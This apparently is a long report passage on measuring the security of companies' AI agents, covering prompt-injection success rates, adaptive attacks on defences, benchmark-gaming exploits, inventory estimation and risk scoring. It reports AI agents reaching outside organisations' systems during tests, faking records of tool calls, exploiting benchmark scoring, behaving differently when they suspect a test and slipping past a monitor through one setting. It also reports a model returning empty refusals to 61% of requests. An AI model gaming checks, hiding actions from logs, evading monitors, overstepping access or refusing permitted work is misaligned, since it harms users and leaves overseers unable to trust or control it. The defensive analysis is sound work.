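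Some victims can't disclose a breach because they don't know about it. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests it had meant to keep isolated. According to The Deep View, none of the three had detected this. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test transcripts. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* that it began the review only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar problem. If Anthropic hadn't kept transcripts, the incidents might never have been discovered.

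Victims also write most of the accounts of incidents, and they have reasons to make the intruder look formidable. Cloudflare attributed the Drift theft to an "advanced threat actor" and described careful reconnaissance over several days. David Bradbury of Okta, which lost nothing, told CyberScoop that the attackers were "not persistent" and had probably run a single script against everyone. Both may have described what they saw accurately, since the attackers got much further at Cloudflare.

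Early accounts of an incident can change substantially. WorkOS's first bulletin described its incident as part of a trend of intruders using AI agents, but four days later the company announced that a researcher had caused it by accident. Trend Micro first dated the start of the Context.ai intrusion to around June 2024, and later corrected this to approximately February 2026. The original date would imply that the intruder went unnoticed for well over a year longer.

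More incident reports will not solve these problems by themselves. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) covers three disclosures, all from companies that were breached. Plenty of other companies must have an old internal tool, a forgotten token or an employee who clicked "Allow All", and have not been breached. To find out how much a missing record raises the risk, researchers would have to compare breached companies with similar ones that were not.

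The Drift theft would suit such a study unusually well, because companies became targets by having connected Drift, however good their own security was. Researchers could use Salesforce's logs to find where the stolen tokens worked and where they failed. They could then ask each company what it had known about its Drift token in July 2025, including its scope, whether anyone still used it, and which addresses it worked from. With 700 companies, they might be able to estimate how much each of these mattered.

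## What attack tests and benchmarks can establish

A company can ask testers to attack one of its agents to find out, before a breach, whether a stranger can control it. There is a good case for doing this before anyone finishes an inventory. If a tester's email makes the furniture retailer's support agent send out its customer list, the retailer knows that the agent is insecure, and no survey or supplier's certificate could show this as clearly. The tester needs only the support address to begin. *Securing the AI Agent* points out that some weaknesses appear only when somebody interacts with the running agent, so testing can also find faults that no document lists.

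A team can test only the agents it knows about. A test in which most attacks fail is harder to interpret. The result is usually a percentage, which can vary widely for the same model depending on how the testers attacked and what they counted.

### How testers arrive at a percentage

The usual result of a prompt-injection test is an attack success rate, the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. To interpret it, a reader needs to know the target, what the attacker knew, how many attempts the attacker had, and what counted as a success.

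*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes all four for a public contest on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan. In the contest, 464 people attacked agents built on 13 models for a share of $40,000. Each of the 41 scenarios had an ordinary task, such as checking a user's email for anything urgent, and a place where the attacker could insert text, such as the body of one message. It also had a harmful action for the attacker to cause, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read. Attackers could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, whereas real attackers would often have to guess both.

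In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if software confirmed the harmful action and an AI judge found that the agent's final reply gave the user no sign of it. The second condition lowers the rates considerably. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but hid it in only about half of those, so its published rate is 8.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has a published rate of 0.5%, but its rate of harmful actions works out at about 2%. A refund paid to a thief costs the retailer the same amount whether or not the agent mentions it, so the rates of harmful actions are more relevant for this purpose.

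The choice of denominator matters just as much. Contestants made 271,588 distinct attempts and, after seeing the agent's response to each, submitted 67,634 for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of the attempts but 12.8% of the submissions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest with over 62,000 successes in about 1.8 million attempts, or roughly 3.4%, yet its results table gives an overall rate of 12.7%, presumably because the table leaves out many of the attempts.

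### What the strongest recent tests found

Contestants successfully attacked every model in the 2026 contest. They succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta helped to design the contest and had models in it, but contestants saw only anonymous names for the models, so they could not favour a particular company.

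The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a separate Gray Swan benchmark that also tested Opus 4.5. Together, the two tests produced at least six success rates for attacks on this model.

| What the testers counted | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| All attempts in the contest | 0.5% |
| Contest attacks that had already broken at least one model | 2.5% |
| One "very strong" attack in the separate benchmark | 4.7% |
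| Ten attempts in that benchmark | 33.6% |
| Contest scenarios in which anyone succeeded | 35.1% |
| One hundred attempts in that benchmark | 63% |

All six figures can be correct. A vendor will prefer to quote the first, but a company that expects a persistent attacker should look at the last three. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, because real attackers would know less. But the rates are averages that include beginners' failed attempts, so a skilled attacker could succeed more than 0.5% of the time.

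Newer models resist prompt injection much better. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results, covers attacks on agents that operate a computer through its screen. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, and 0.43% of the time against Claude Mythos Preview two months later. By the summer, attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent had failed in all 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a more general Gray Swan test, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

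Buyers should check that a quoted figure is about prompt injection. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, also covers how often the model refuses malicious requests from users.

Defences added to a model have done worse than the newest models themselves. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or general-purpose attack software not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues kept revising their attacks based on the results, and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Spotlighting, which marks the text that the model should trust, let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but over 95% of the adapted ones. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained on examples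 of attacks, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

Keeping the MELON defence secret would have helped only a little. MELON runs the agent a second time on a different task to see whether it makes the same tool calls. Attackers who had no information about MELON beat it 76% of the time, and attackers who knew exactly how it worked beat it 95% of the time.

These rates can't be compared with the contest's 0.5% to 8.5%, because an automated attacker could revise its text many times before the researchers recorded a success or failure. Nasr and colleagues also assumed plenty of computing power, because they were testing whether the defences could be beaten, not how much it would cost. They accept that filters can still stop unsophisticated attackers. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human contestants in a competition with more than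 500 participants collectively succeeded every time.

### Three hundred failed attacks

Suppose the retailer's testers send its support agent 300 hostile emails and none succeeds. If each email had the same chance $p$ of success, independently of the others, the chance of 300 failures would be $(1-p)^{300}$. This equals 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01.$$

At 95% confidence, the testers can therefore rule out a success rate above about 1%, but not one just below it. If 2,000 hostile emails arrive, up to about 20 could succeed on average. After $n$ attempts without a success, the highest plausible success rate is about $3/n$, so the retailer would need about 6,000 such attempts to show that 2,000 hostile emails would produce less than one success on average.

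The same calculation applies to published results. If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of the situations Opus 5 will face, its true failure rate could still be as high as 2.3%. Mythos Preview, without extra safeguards, failed one of 148 browser tests, so its true rate could be as high as about 3%. The difference between the two models could easily be due to chance.

Independence between attempts is hard to achieve. Three hundred rewordings of one idea are closer to one trial than to 300, because whatever stops the first will probably stop the rest. In the 2026 contest, one person produced 63 successful attacks by making small changes to a single template, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Testers who had never thought of that template could have sent thousands of other messages and reported a very low success rate.

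Repeated attempts on the same target are not independent. Attackers had a 4.7% chance of success per attempt against Opus 4.5, which would have given them a 38% chance within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred if the attempts had been independent. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, apparently because some cases were much harder than others. A company therefore has to measure how often persistent attackers succeed, because it can't calculate this from the single-attempt rate.

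Even if the tests were independent, the 1% limit would hold only if attackers chose their emails the way the testers did. If one in 10,000 possible hostile emails works, a random sample of 300 would miss all the working ones 97% of the time. But an attacker can search until they find one that works, then send it 2,000 times. It wouldn't work every time, because models don't always respond to the same text in the same way. But when Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had originally broken, at least half succeeded again. Someone who already has a working attack on Opus 4.5 should therefore expect a success rate of around 50% rather than 0.5%.

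Searching for an attack that works is therefore more valuable than sending more random messages. If skilled testers spent a fortnight trying hard to break the support agent, changed their approach after each failure and still got nowhere, that would be better evidence than 6,000 messages from a list. However, there is no formula for converting that result into a percentage. Nasr and colleagues write that the most a test can do is "*fail to prove that the defense is broken*".

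### The same model with different credentials

Most published attack success rates come from the tester's own environment, which affects the result. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. *Prompt Injection Robustness* reports that safeguards cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 as a browser agent from 80.41% to 7.43%. A company that puts the same model into its own software may not have those safeguards, and then the lower rate wouldn't apply.

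Suppose, however, that a rate does transfer perfectly and that the retailer uses the same model for its refund agent and its support agent. A successful attack on the refund agent can gain at most £200, while one on the support agent can export 200,000 customer records. The table shows what 2,000 hostile emails would do to each agent, assuming that the emails succeed independently and that every success does as much harm as the agent's permissions allow.

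| Chance that one hostile email succeeds | Refund agent: average loss | Support agent: chance of losing the customer list |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | £4,000 | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | £400 | 86% |
| 0.01% | £40 | 18% |

If 1% of attacks succeed, the retailer could probably afford the losses from the refund agent, but the support agent is almost certain to cause a serious breach. A model ten times as resistant would barely reduce that risk, because the attacker needs only one success. Removing the support agent's export tool would reduce it far more, because an attacker would then have to take records one at a time through the lookup tool.

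A model's score is useful for choosing between two models for the same job if the testers attacked both in the same way. A director can't use it to work out how much the company stands to lose.

### Testing the system in use

Testing the retailer's actual agent, with its own tools, credentials and data, avoids having to assume that a result for the model also holds for the deployment. It can also reveal faults that come from a combination of parts. But the testers need to know a good deal before they start.

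In the contest, the organisers chose the harmful action and told the attackers what it was. At the retailer, somebody has to draw up that list. The contest's attackers could also see which tools the agent had used so far. If the retailer's testers had only that view, they would know about the three tools that the support agent used in the past 90 days, and would have no reason to try the export tool. They could ask the agent what else it can do, but its answer might be incomplete or wrong. To cover all the serious outcomes, they need:

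- the full list of twelve actions, with the limits on each
- every route by which a stranger's text can arrive
- what the database key permits, so that they can tell a blocked request from one the agent never made
- which data is confidential and which actions would be improper, so that they recognise a success
- the version of the model, the instructions and the settings

Nearly all of this information comes from the inventory record. Testers need that record most when their attacks fail, because without it nobody can say what the attacks failed to achieve.

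The testers also need a reliable way to tell whether an attack succeeded. They can't rely on the agent's reply, because thousands of attacks in the contest caused a harmful action without any sign of it in the reply. Tencent's scanner, described in *Securing the AI Agent*, tests agents with canary tokens, which are unique strings that appear in the output only if the agent has disclosed something it should have kept private. The retailer could add a fictitious customer to its database and watch for that customer's address in outgoing mail.

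Testing on the live system is risky because a successful attack exports real customer data. A copy filled with fictitious customers is safer, but the result applies to the live agent only if the copy has the same tools and permissions, which somebody has to check.

Some models may also recognise a test and act differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5, an AI judge found evidence inside the model that it was treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a real choice. The audits covered the model's general behaviour, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives little estimate of how, or how much, that behaviour changed. If models are more careful when they suspect a test, an email from "Test Customer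 7" could make the support agent look safer than it is. Testers can reduce this risk by modelling their emails on real complaints.

### High scores without the work

A buyer often can't attack a vendor's system and has to rely on published benchmark scores. In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that many of the best-known agent benchmarks will give a high score to an agent that completes none of the tasks. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that the team's software, without solving a single task, scored 100% on six of them, about 98% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, a test of using a desktop computer.

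The following month, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to ten benchmarks and scored above 90% on nine. It describes 219 flaws. One affected SWE-bench Verified, which gives agents real bugs to fix and then runs tests to check the fix. The agent could alter the environment in which the tests ran, so nine lines of code were enough to make every test report a pass.

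An agent may not have cheated on a benchmark that allowed it to, so the finding doesn't show that published scores are false. But some agents do cheat. Wang and colleagues cite a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench that had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the project's history. They also cite METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that two leading models of 2025 exploited the scoring in more than 30% of runs without being asked to.

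Repairing the benchmarks was much like defending against prompt injection. After one round of patches, the original exploits almost stopped working, but the Berkeley software found new ones when it searched again. The patches cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. Those four were already better designed. For example, they kept the agent well away from the scoring software. After three rounds, fewer than 10% of their tasks were exploitable, and the Berkeley software could no longer exploit any tasks in OSWorld or another benchmark, WebArena.

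These benchmarks measure how well agents work, not how well they resist attack, but a security test can have the same flaw. If the retailer's testers relied on a log the agent writes to judge whether an attack succeeded, a manipulated agent could leave out the harmful action. The payment software's records and the mail server's log are better evidence because the agent can't edit them.

Security tests can also reward an agent for doing nothing, because an inactive agent resists every attack. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a review that found implementation flaws in more than half of the benchmarks it examined, reports that agents could pass some tasks in τ-bench by doing nothing. In a comparison by Reco, a security vendor, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 earned nearly identical safety scores, but Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time, while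 Opus 4.8 did so 1% of the time and usually explained what it had refused. If one line of planted text in a shared document made the retailer's agent go silent, the attacker would have stolen nothing, but customers would get no answers. The safety score doesn't show which of the two models would finish a customer's legitimate request.

Other benchmarks work as designed but measure something a company can't use. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks for AI safety, a field that includes biased and toxic output as well as attacks. Of these, 81% tested only for risks the designers had defined in advance, and 79% relied mainly on pass and fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled justification for their scale. On a pass-or-fail benchmark, an attack that makes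 the support agent reveal its instructions counts as much as one that exports the customer list.

Yu and colleagues convert a score into a risk by combining the failure rate with how often the dangerous situation arises in real use and how much harm each failure does. In their worked example, systems with similar scores differ about tenfold in risk. The retailer can estimate the harm from its own records, but it probably doesn't know how many of its emails are hostile. A filter that detects injections could provide a count, but only of the attacks it recognises. Nasr and colleagues tested four such filters, and their adapted attacks got past the best one 71% of the time.

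## What a useful assessment would measure

A security team can measure more than the success rate of attacks. Most of the other numbers come from the inventory record and take much less work than running attacks for two weeks. All of these numbers can mislead, often because someone can improve them without making the company safer.

### Estimating how many agents remain unfound

Coverage is the share of a company's AI systems that its inventory lists, so measuring it means estimating how many are missing. Ecologists have the same problem when estimating how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch some more and see how many have marks.

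A security team can treat two discovery methods as the two catches. Suppose the furniture retailer's network logs reveal 60 agents, its endpoint scans reveal 50, and 30 agents appear in both. The logs found 30 of the scans' 50 agents, or 60%. If the logs find 60% of all the retailer's agents, then the 60 they found are 60% of 100. In general, if the methods find $n_1$ and $n_2$ agents, with $m$ in common, the estimated total is

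$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{60 \times 50}{30} = 100.$$

The retailer has found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 agents, or about 80% of the estimated total. That estimate is imprecise even if the method works perfectly. A standard 95% range for the total runs from about 84 to 115, so the retailer could be missing between 4 and 35 agents.

The formula assumes that the two methods are independent, meaning that an agent found by one method is no more likely than other agents to be found by the second. In practice, some agents are easy to find by any method. Suppose the retailer has 100 agents: 50 commercial products that each method finds 90% of the time, and 50 home-made scripts that each method finds 10% of the time. Each method would find about 50 agents, with 41 in common, and the formula would give a total of 61. The retailer would know about 59 agents and believe its coverage was 97%, when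 it was 59%. Agents that neither method can find, such as those in a forgotten cloud account, don't affect the estimate.

Epidemiologists have the same trouble when they estimate how many cases of a disease went unrecorded. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that a hospital doctor who codes a diagnosis often also notifies the other registers, so the registers overlap too much and the estimate comes out too low. It recommends using at least three sources. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* points out that with only two, nobody can directly test whether the sources are independent.

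Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, measured how badly a shared weakness can distort an estimate. Each run of the main experiment replayed about 330 actions from recorded agent sessions. Partway through, Theodoro shut down both of the programs that forwarded the agents' logs, then restarted them. An estimate from the two logs alone fell 54 actions short on average, and its 95% range contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. Theodoro then added the final state of the agents' environment and the messages they had sent, which were recorded without passing through those programs. With this addition, the range contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs, mostly because of laptop timing problems. If all of those count as failures, the range still contained the true number in 90% of runs.

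A company can copy this approach by merging the methods that share a weakness and comparing the result with a source that doesn't share it. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* did this for unreported deaths, merging two official sources that depended heavily on each other and comparing them with church records. Network logs and endpoint scans both work best on company laptops in the office, so the retailer could merge them and compare the result with expense claims for AI services, or with the customer database's own log of which programs connect to it.

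Some errors make the estimate too high. If five of the 30 shared agents have different names in the two lists and go unmatched, the estimate rises to 120. It also rises if the scans run a month after the logs and find agents that didn't exist before. Most companies probably have more trouble with shared blind spots, which make the estimate too low, so the retailer should treat 100 as a likely minimum. Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, propose estimating only the members of a population whose chance of capture exceeds some threshold, because the total may be impossible to estimate reliably when some members are much harder to catch. The retailer could then make the weaker but defensible claim that it has found most of the agents its methods can find.

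### Reach and unused permissions

The simplest way to measure an agent's reach is to count the records its credential can retrieve and list the actions its tools and credential allow. The support agent can retrieve 200,000 customer records and take twelve actions. The assessor should get the record count by running a query with the agent's own key, because the documentation may describe the access the developer intended rather than the access the key gives.

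A count gives every record the same weight, although a stolen phone number does less harm than a stolen medical note. The retailer also needs separate figures for a stranger who sends emails and a thief who has the key.

Excess permission is the share of granted actions that the agent doesn't use:

$$E = \frac{\text{actions granted} - \text{actions used}}{\text{actions granted}} = \frac{12 - 3}{12} = 75\%.$$

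Excess permission, the share of an agent's permissions that it doesn't use, is easy to calculate and helps identify permissions to remove, but it is a poor measure of danger. If the retailer removes just the tool that exports customer lists, excess permission falls only from 75% to 73%, although the agent can no longer take its most damaging action. If the retailer instead removes the other eight unused tools and keeps the export tool, the figure falls to 25%, but a stranger can still take the whole customer list. The result also depends on the period measured, since the agent may use some permissions only once a year.

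### Keys, combinations, logs and drills

Credential age is the number of days since a credential was issued. The retailer could reset it to zero for the support agent by putting a new key in the same unprotected configuration file, and if it forgot to revoke the old key, a thief could use either one. The age of the oldest key that still works is a better measure than the average, because nine new keys and one 400-day-old key have an average age of only 40 days.

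A useful assessment would measure the share of agents that combine private data, untrusted input and an outbound channel, which is the most dangerous combination. If ten of the retailer's 40 listed agents have all three, the share is 25%. If the retailer then finds 20 more agents, all harmless, the share falls to 17%, although the ten dangerous ones haven't changed. A director should therefore also ask how many agents have all three, and what each of them can reach.

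Log coverage is the share of an agent's actions that appear in its log. The retailer can estimate it by comparing the log with a record that the agent doesn't control. If the mail server sent 500 messages for the support agent and the agent's log contains 490 of them, log coverage for email is 98%. Lookups send no mail and change no data, so to estimate coverage for them, the retailer would have to compare the agent's log with the database's access log.

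Even a high percentage of recorded entries is reassuring only if the missing ones are ordinary. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an investigation of the agents that attacked Hugging Face from inside OpenAI. About 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and agents had used techniques for faking the record of their tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts investigators reviewed. Theodoro also simulated logs that lost certain actions more often than others. When the loss was a fifth higher for actions that left no trace in the environment, the 95% range contained the true number only 19% of the time, and nothing in the result indicated that the range was unreliable.

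Test results need to list the number of attempts, the number of successes, the version and the date for each of the four layers in Tencent's scheme. A single pass rate would hide the important failures. If the retailer's infrastructure passes 1,000 automatic checks and its agent resists 297 of 300 hostile emails, the overall pass rate is 99.8%, even though a stranger has taken control of the agent three times. The results must also distinguish "not tested" from "no flaws found".

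The last two measures come from drills. The time to revoke a credential runs from the decision to revoke it until someone tries the old credential and it fails. The time to name everyone affected runs from a pretend theft until the team has a list of customers it would have to notify. A drill on a Tuesday afternoon, with the database administrator at her desk, will give shorter times than a real theft on a Saturday night. But it will still show whether anybody knows which other programs use the credential. Nobody had checked this for the support agent's credential.

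### The support agent before and after

Suppose the retailer removes the nine unused actions and limits the agent to the records of customers with an open support ticket, usually about 40 people. Limiting it to the sender's own record would be tighter, but the database can check which tickets are open and not which email the agent is reading. The retailer also issues a new key and runs its tests and drills.

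| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Records a stranger could reach by email | 200,000 | About 40 at a time |
| Records a thief with the key could reach | 200,000 | About 40 at a time, if the database enforces the limit |
| Actions granted | 12 | 3 |
| Excess permission | 75% | 0% |
| Age of the key | 400 days | New |
| Private data, untrusted input and an outbound channel | Yes | Yes |
| Hostile emails that succeeded | 3 of 300 | 3 of 300 |
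| Log coverage for email | Not measured | 98% |
| Time to revoke the key | Unknown | 20 minutes |
| Time to name everyone affected | Unknown | 3 hours |

The attack success rate is still 1%, because the retailer hasn't changed the model. If each success exposes every record within reach, one hostile email used to expose 0.01 × 200,000 = 2,000 records on average, and now exposes 0.4. To get the same improvement from a better model alone, the retailer would have to cut the success rate by a factor of 5,000, to one in 500,000. Its testers would have to send about 1.5 million hostile emails without a success to demonstrate that rate, but they can check a database rule in an afternoon.

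The figure of 40 slightly understates the exposure. If a ticket stays open for two days on average, about 20 customers open a new one each day, and an attacker who controlled the agent for a month could collect about 640 records. An attacker might also gain access to another customer's record by forging the sender's address and opening a ticket in that customer's name. Both outcomes are much less serious than losing 200,000 records, but a director should hear about them.

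The agent also still has the full dangerous combination. Its excess permission of 0% means only that it uses every permission it has, and it could leak a customer's record just by looking up the customer and sending an email.

### From system documents to attack paths

These measures describe how much an attacker could gain but not how. Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, offer a method for working out the routes, using documents and settings that a company should already have. It has four stages:

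1. Assessors collect the design documents, source code and settings, and draw a data-flow diagram. This shows the programs, the data stores, the outside parties, and the boundaries between what the company trusts and what it doesn't.
2. For each asset, the business rates the harm as low, moderate or high if somebody reads it, alters it or makes it unavailable. The serious combinations become impact scenarios, such as a customer stealing other customers' personal data.
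3. Assessors draw an attack tree for each scenario. The scenario is at the top. Below it are the objectives that an attacker has to achieve, then the techniques for each objective, then the specific ways of using each technique in this system.
4. They rate the likelihood of each specific route from the attacker's skill and the existing controls. Within an objective, the easiest route sets the likelihood. Since the attacker has to achieve every objective, the hardest one sets the likelihood for the whole scenario. A table combines this with the harm to give a risk from 1 to 9.

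Van hamme and colleagues applied the method to OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that can run commands, browse the web and send messages. They imagined a developer who runs a small booking platform and uses OpenClaw to answer support email, giving it access to the live customer database. They identified seven assets and nine impact scenarios, and rated the harm as high in eight of the scenarios.

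In the scenario closest to the retailer's, a malicious customer hides instructions in an email attachment to obtain other customers' data. The attacker has to manipulate the agent and get the data out. Both are easy in the default setup, so the risk is 9. Running the agent's commands in a sandbox without network access leaves the risk at 9, because the agent's messaging tool runs outside the sandbox and can still send email. The agent can also put data into the web address of an image, which the developer's Telegram app then loads automatically.

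The risk falls to 3 when the developer restricts who the agent can email and removes suspicious web addresses from its replies. The likelihood of manipulating the agent stays high. As with the support agent, the improvement comes entirely from limiting what a manipulated agent can do.

The restriction on email probably helps less than Van hamme and colleagues suggest. The agent's job is to answer customers, and the attacker is a customer, so a list of permitted recipients that lets the agent do its job would also let it write to the attacker. Limiting which records the agent can read seems more dependable. In their method, that would reduce the harm rather than the likelihood, and a high likelihood of low harm also gives a risk of 3.

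In another scenario, the developer asks OpenClaw to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days, but the agent leaves out the payment condition and cancels paid ones too. This risk falls from 6 to 3 if the agent's database login is read-only. The attack tests in this report's earlier examples would never have found this risk because it doesn't involve an attacker.

All of these scores are judgements about an imagined system that nobody attacked, and a fall from 9 to 3 doesn't mean that two-thirds of the risk has gone. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that assessors can miss routes they don't know about, and that looking only at the easiest route may understate the risk if there are also several moderately difficult ones. They have tried the method on a system with only one agent. The retailer would benefit most from the diagram and the trees, which would show the image trick or a forgotten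 mail tool before anyone spent money on a sandbox.

### A score, a level or an argument

A security team has to present all this in a form other people can use, such as a risk score, a maturity level or a written argument.

The best-developed score for agents is OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which reached version 0.8 in March 2026, as Huang (2026) announced in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. It starts from a flaw's score under CVSS, the usual scale for the severity of software flaws, which runs from 0 to 10. The assessor then gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten factors, including its autonomy, tools and memory. If $B$ is the CVSS score, $F$ the sum of the ten factors, $T$ a multiplier for how far anyone has exploited the flaw, and $M$ a multiplier for existing protections, then

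$$\text{AIVSS} = \left[B + (10 - B) \times \frac{F}{10} \times T\right] \times M.$$

A score is most useful when engineers have fifty flaws to fix and time for only ten. It can also help them choose the right repair. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goals of an online assistant. The flaw's CVSS score is only 2.1, but the assistant's factors add up to 6.5 and the final score is 7.1. OWASP advises that when most of the score comes from the agent's factors, restricting the agent will help more than patching the flaw.

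The score may barely change even when the possible harm changes greatly. Suppose an assessor gives the support agent's weakness to hostile emails a CVSS score of 7.0, a factor sum of 5.5 and the default multipliers ($T$ = 0.97 and $M$ = 1). The result is 8.6. Limiting the agent to three actions and 40 records might lower its score for tools from 1 to 0.5, which reduces the result to 8.5. The assessor could also count the new limits as protection. Rating them "strong" sets $M$ to 0.67 and lowers the score to 5.7, while rating them "partial" gives 7.0. The assessor could also lower the CVSS score, since a successful attack now exposes less data. The score can therefore reflect the improvement, but how much depends on a few coarse judgements that a director would never see.

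OWASP describes the 0.67 as provisional, advises readers to compare severity bands instead of decimals, and warns against averaging scores across flaws. A company-wide average AIVSS score would therefore be meaningless. The score also applies only to known flaws, so an unexamined agent has no score.

A maturity level describes the organisation instead. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026) divides an AI security programme into twelve categories, such as governance, identity and incident response, and describes five levels for each. Level 1 means the organisation has no AI-specific capability, and level 5 means it has an automated programme that keeps improving. The model suits a board that is setting a budget, because it shows which parts of the programme are weak, and strengthening one part, such as the process for issuing credentials, would help every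 agent the company builds. The Alliance sensibly advises against aiming for level 5 in every category, because the cost often outweighs the benefit.

But like BSIMM, the model mostly provides evidence of effort, and a company could reach level 4 in most categories and still have the support agent. The Alliance says its model does not show whether a particular AI project is secure, and refers readers to its AI Controls Matrix and a matching questionnaire for that. The objection is therefore to people who present a maturity level as an answer to whether a system is secure. Comparing companies is a harder problem, because each may replace the model's indicators with its own. In May, Mogull (2026) reported in *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* that the overall structure had drawn more than 600 public comments, but that the indicators had not yet gone through public review.

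A written argument consists of bounded claims about one system, like those for the refund agent. Unlike a score of 8.5 or a rating of level 4, it lets a reader find the weak point and test it. For example, someone who doubts that the database enforces the 40-record limit can ask for the rule and try to break it.

Arguments take longer to write and read, and a director can't easily compare forty of them. The author can also choose claims that are easy to prove and leave out the one that matters. An impact assessment like the one in MATRA helps prevent this, because the team can require a claim, or an admission that there is none, for every high-harm scenario. The team can save time by writing full arguments only for the agents with the greatest reach.

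A director deciding whether to keep an AI support agent running needs a written argument about what an outsider could take through it. A score can help engineers decide what to fix first, and a maturity level can help the board decide what to fund, but neither covers what an outsider could take.

### What outside assessors need to see

Readers may reasonably distrust an argument that the security team wrote about its own work. Outside assessors can check it, provided they see more than the argument itself. Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies developing the most advanced AI models give assessors the same access as employees who do similar work, including access to live systems, staff, and documents such as logs and incident reports. If the company refuses a request, it should explain why.

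Two early assessments suggest that assessors' access affects what they can find. In March 2026, one person from METR spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its own agents. The tester found that changing one setting could make the monitoring software misclassify an agent's activity, making it much less likely that anyone would check it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to someone who didn't know Anthropic's systems. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not query the model involved or directly access some of the relevant infrastructure data, which limited their conclusions.

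A furniture retailer needs a smaller version of this. Its assessors should be able to read the database's permissions and access log, the live tool list, the agent's settings, the mail server's log and the provider's contract. They should talk to the database administrator and the web team, and attack a copy of the agent after checking that it matches the real one. Their accounts should expire when the work ends, because a thief could use a forgotten login. If the retailer bought the agent, the vendor controls much of this access, and the retailer would have to negotiate it before signing.

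Charnock and colleagues also recommend that assessors control the wording of their report, and that the company be allowed to remove sensitive information but not embarrassing findings. Methods for the assessment remain unsettled. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked specifications for high-quality red teaming as the second most cost-effective priority in AI security.

### Whether to list or restrict first

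A security team might object that all of this depends on an inventory it will never finish. The coverage estimate implies that about 20 agents are missing, and staff will have created more by the time anyone finds them. On this view, the team should stop counting and restrict access by default, so that an unknown agent can't do much.

Spring (2023) makes a similar argument about software flaws in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*. If few undiscovered flaws remain, it makes sense to find and remove them, but if the number is effectively unlimited, it is better to distribute patches quickly and build systems that can withstand an attack. Spring finds no reason to think the number is limited in practice. A company has a finite number of agents, so the comparison isn't exact, but the company faces much the same choice if staff can add enough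 agents in a week to make its list out of date.

Restrictions can protect against agents that nobody has listed, as an approval rule for broad OAuth grants could have done at Vercel. A database that blocks unfamiliar programs will also block the warehouse analyst's script.

However, somebody has to know where to put the restrictions. OpenClaw's sandbox left the risk at 9 because the messaging tool ran outside it. The retailer can't refuse unfamiliar programs until it knows which ones are familiar, and if it guesses wrong, it will break the website or the delivery system. Staff will then demand exceptions, and a list of those exceptions with owners and reasons amounts to an inventory.

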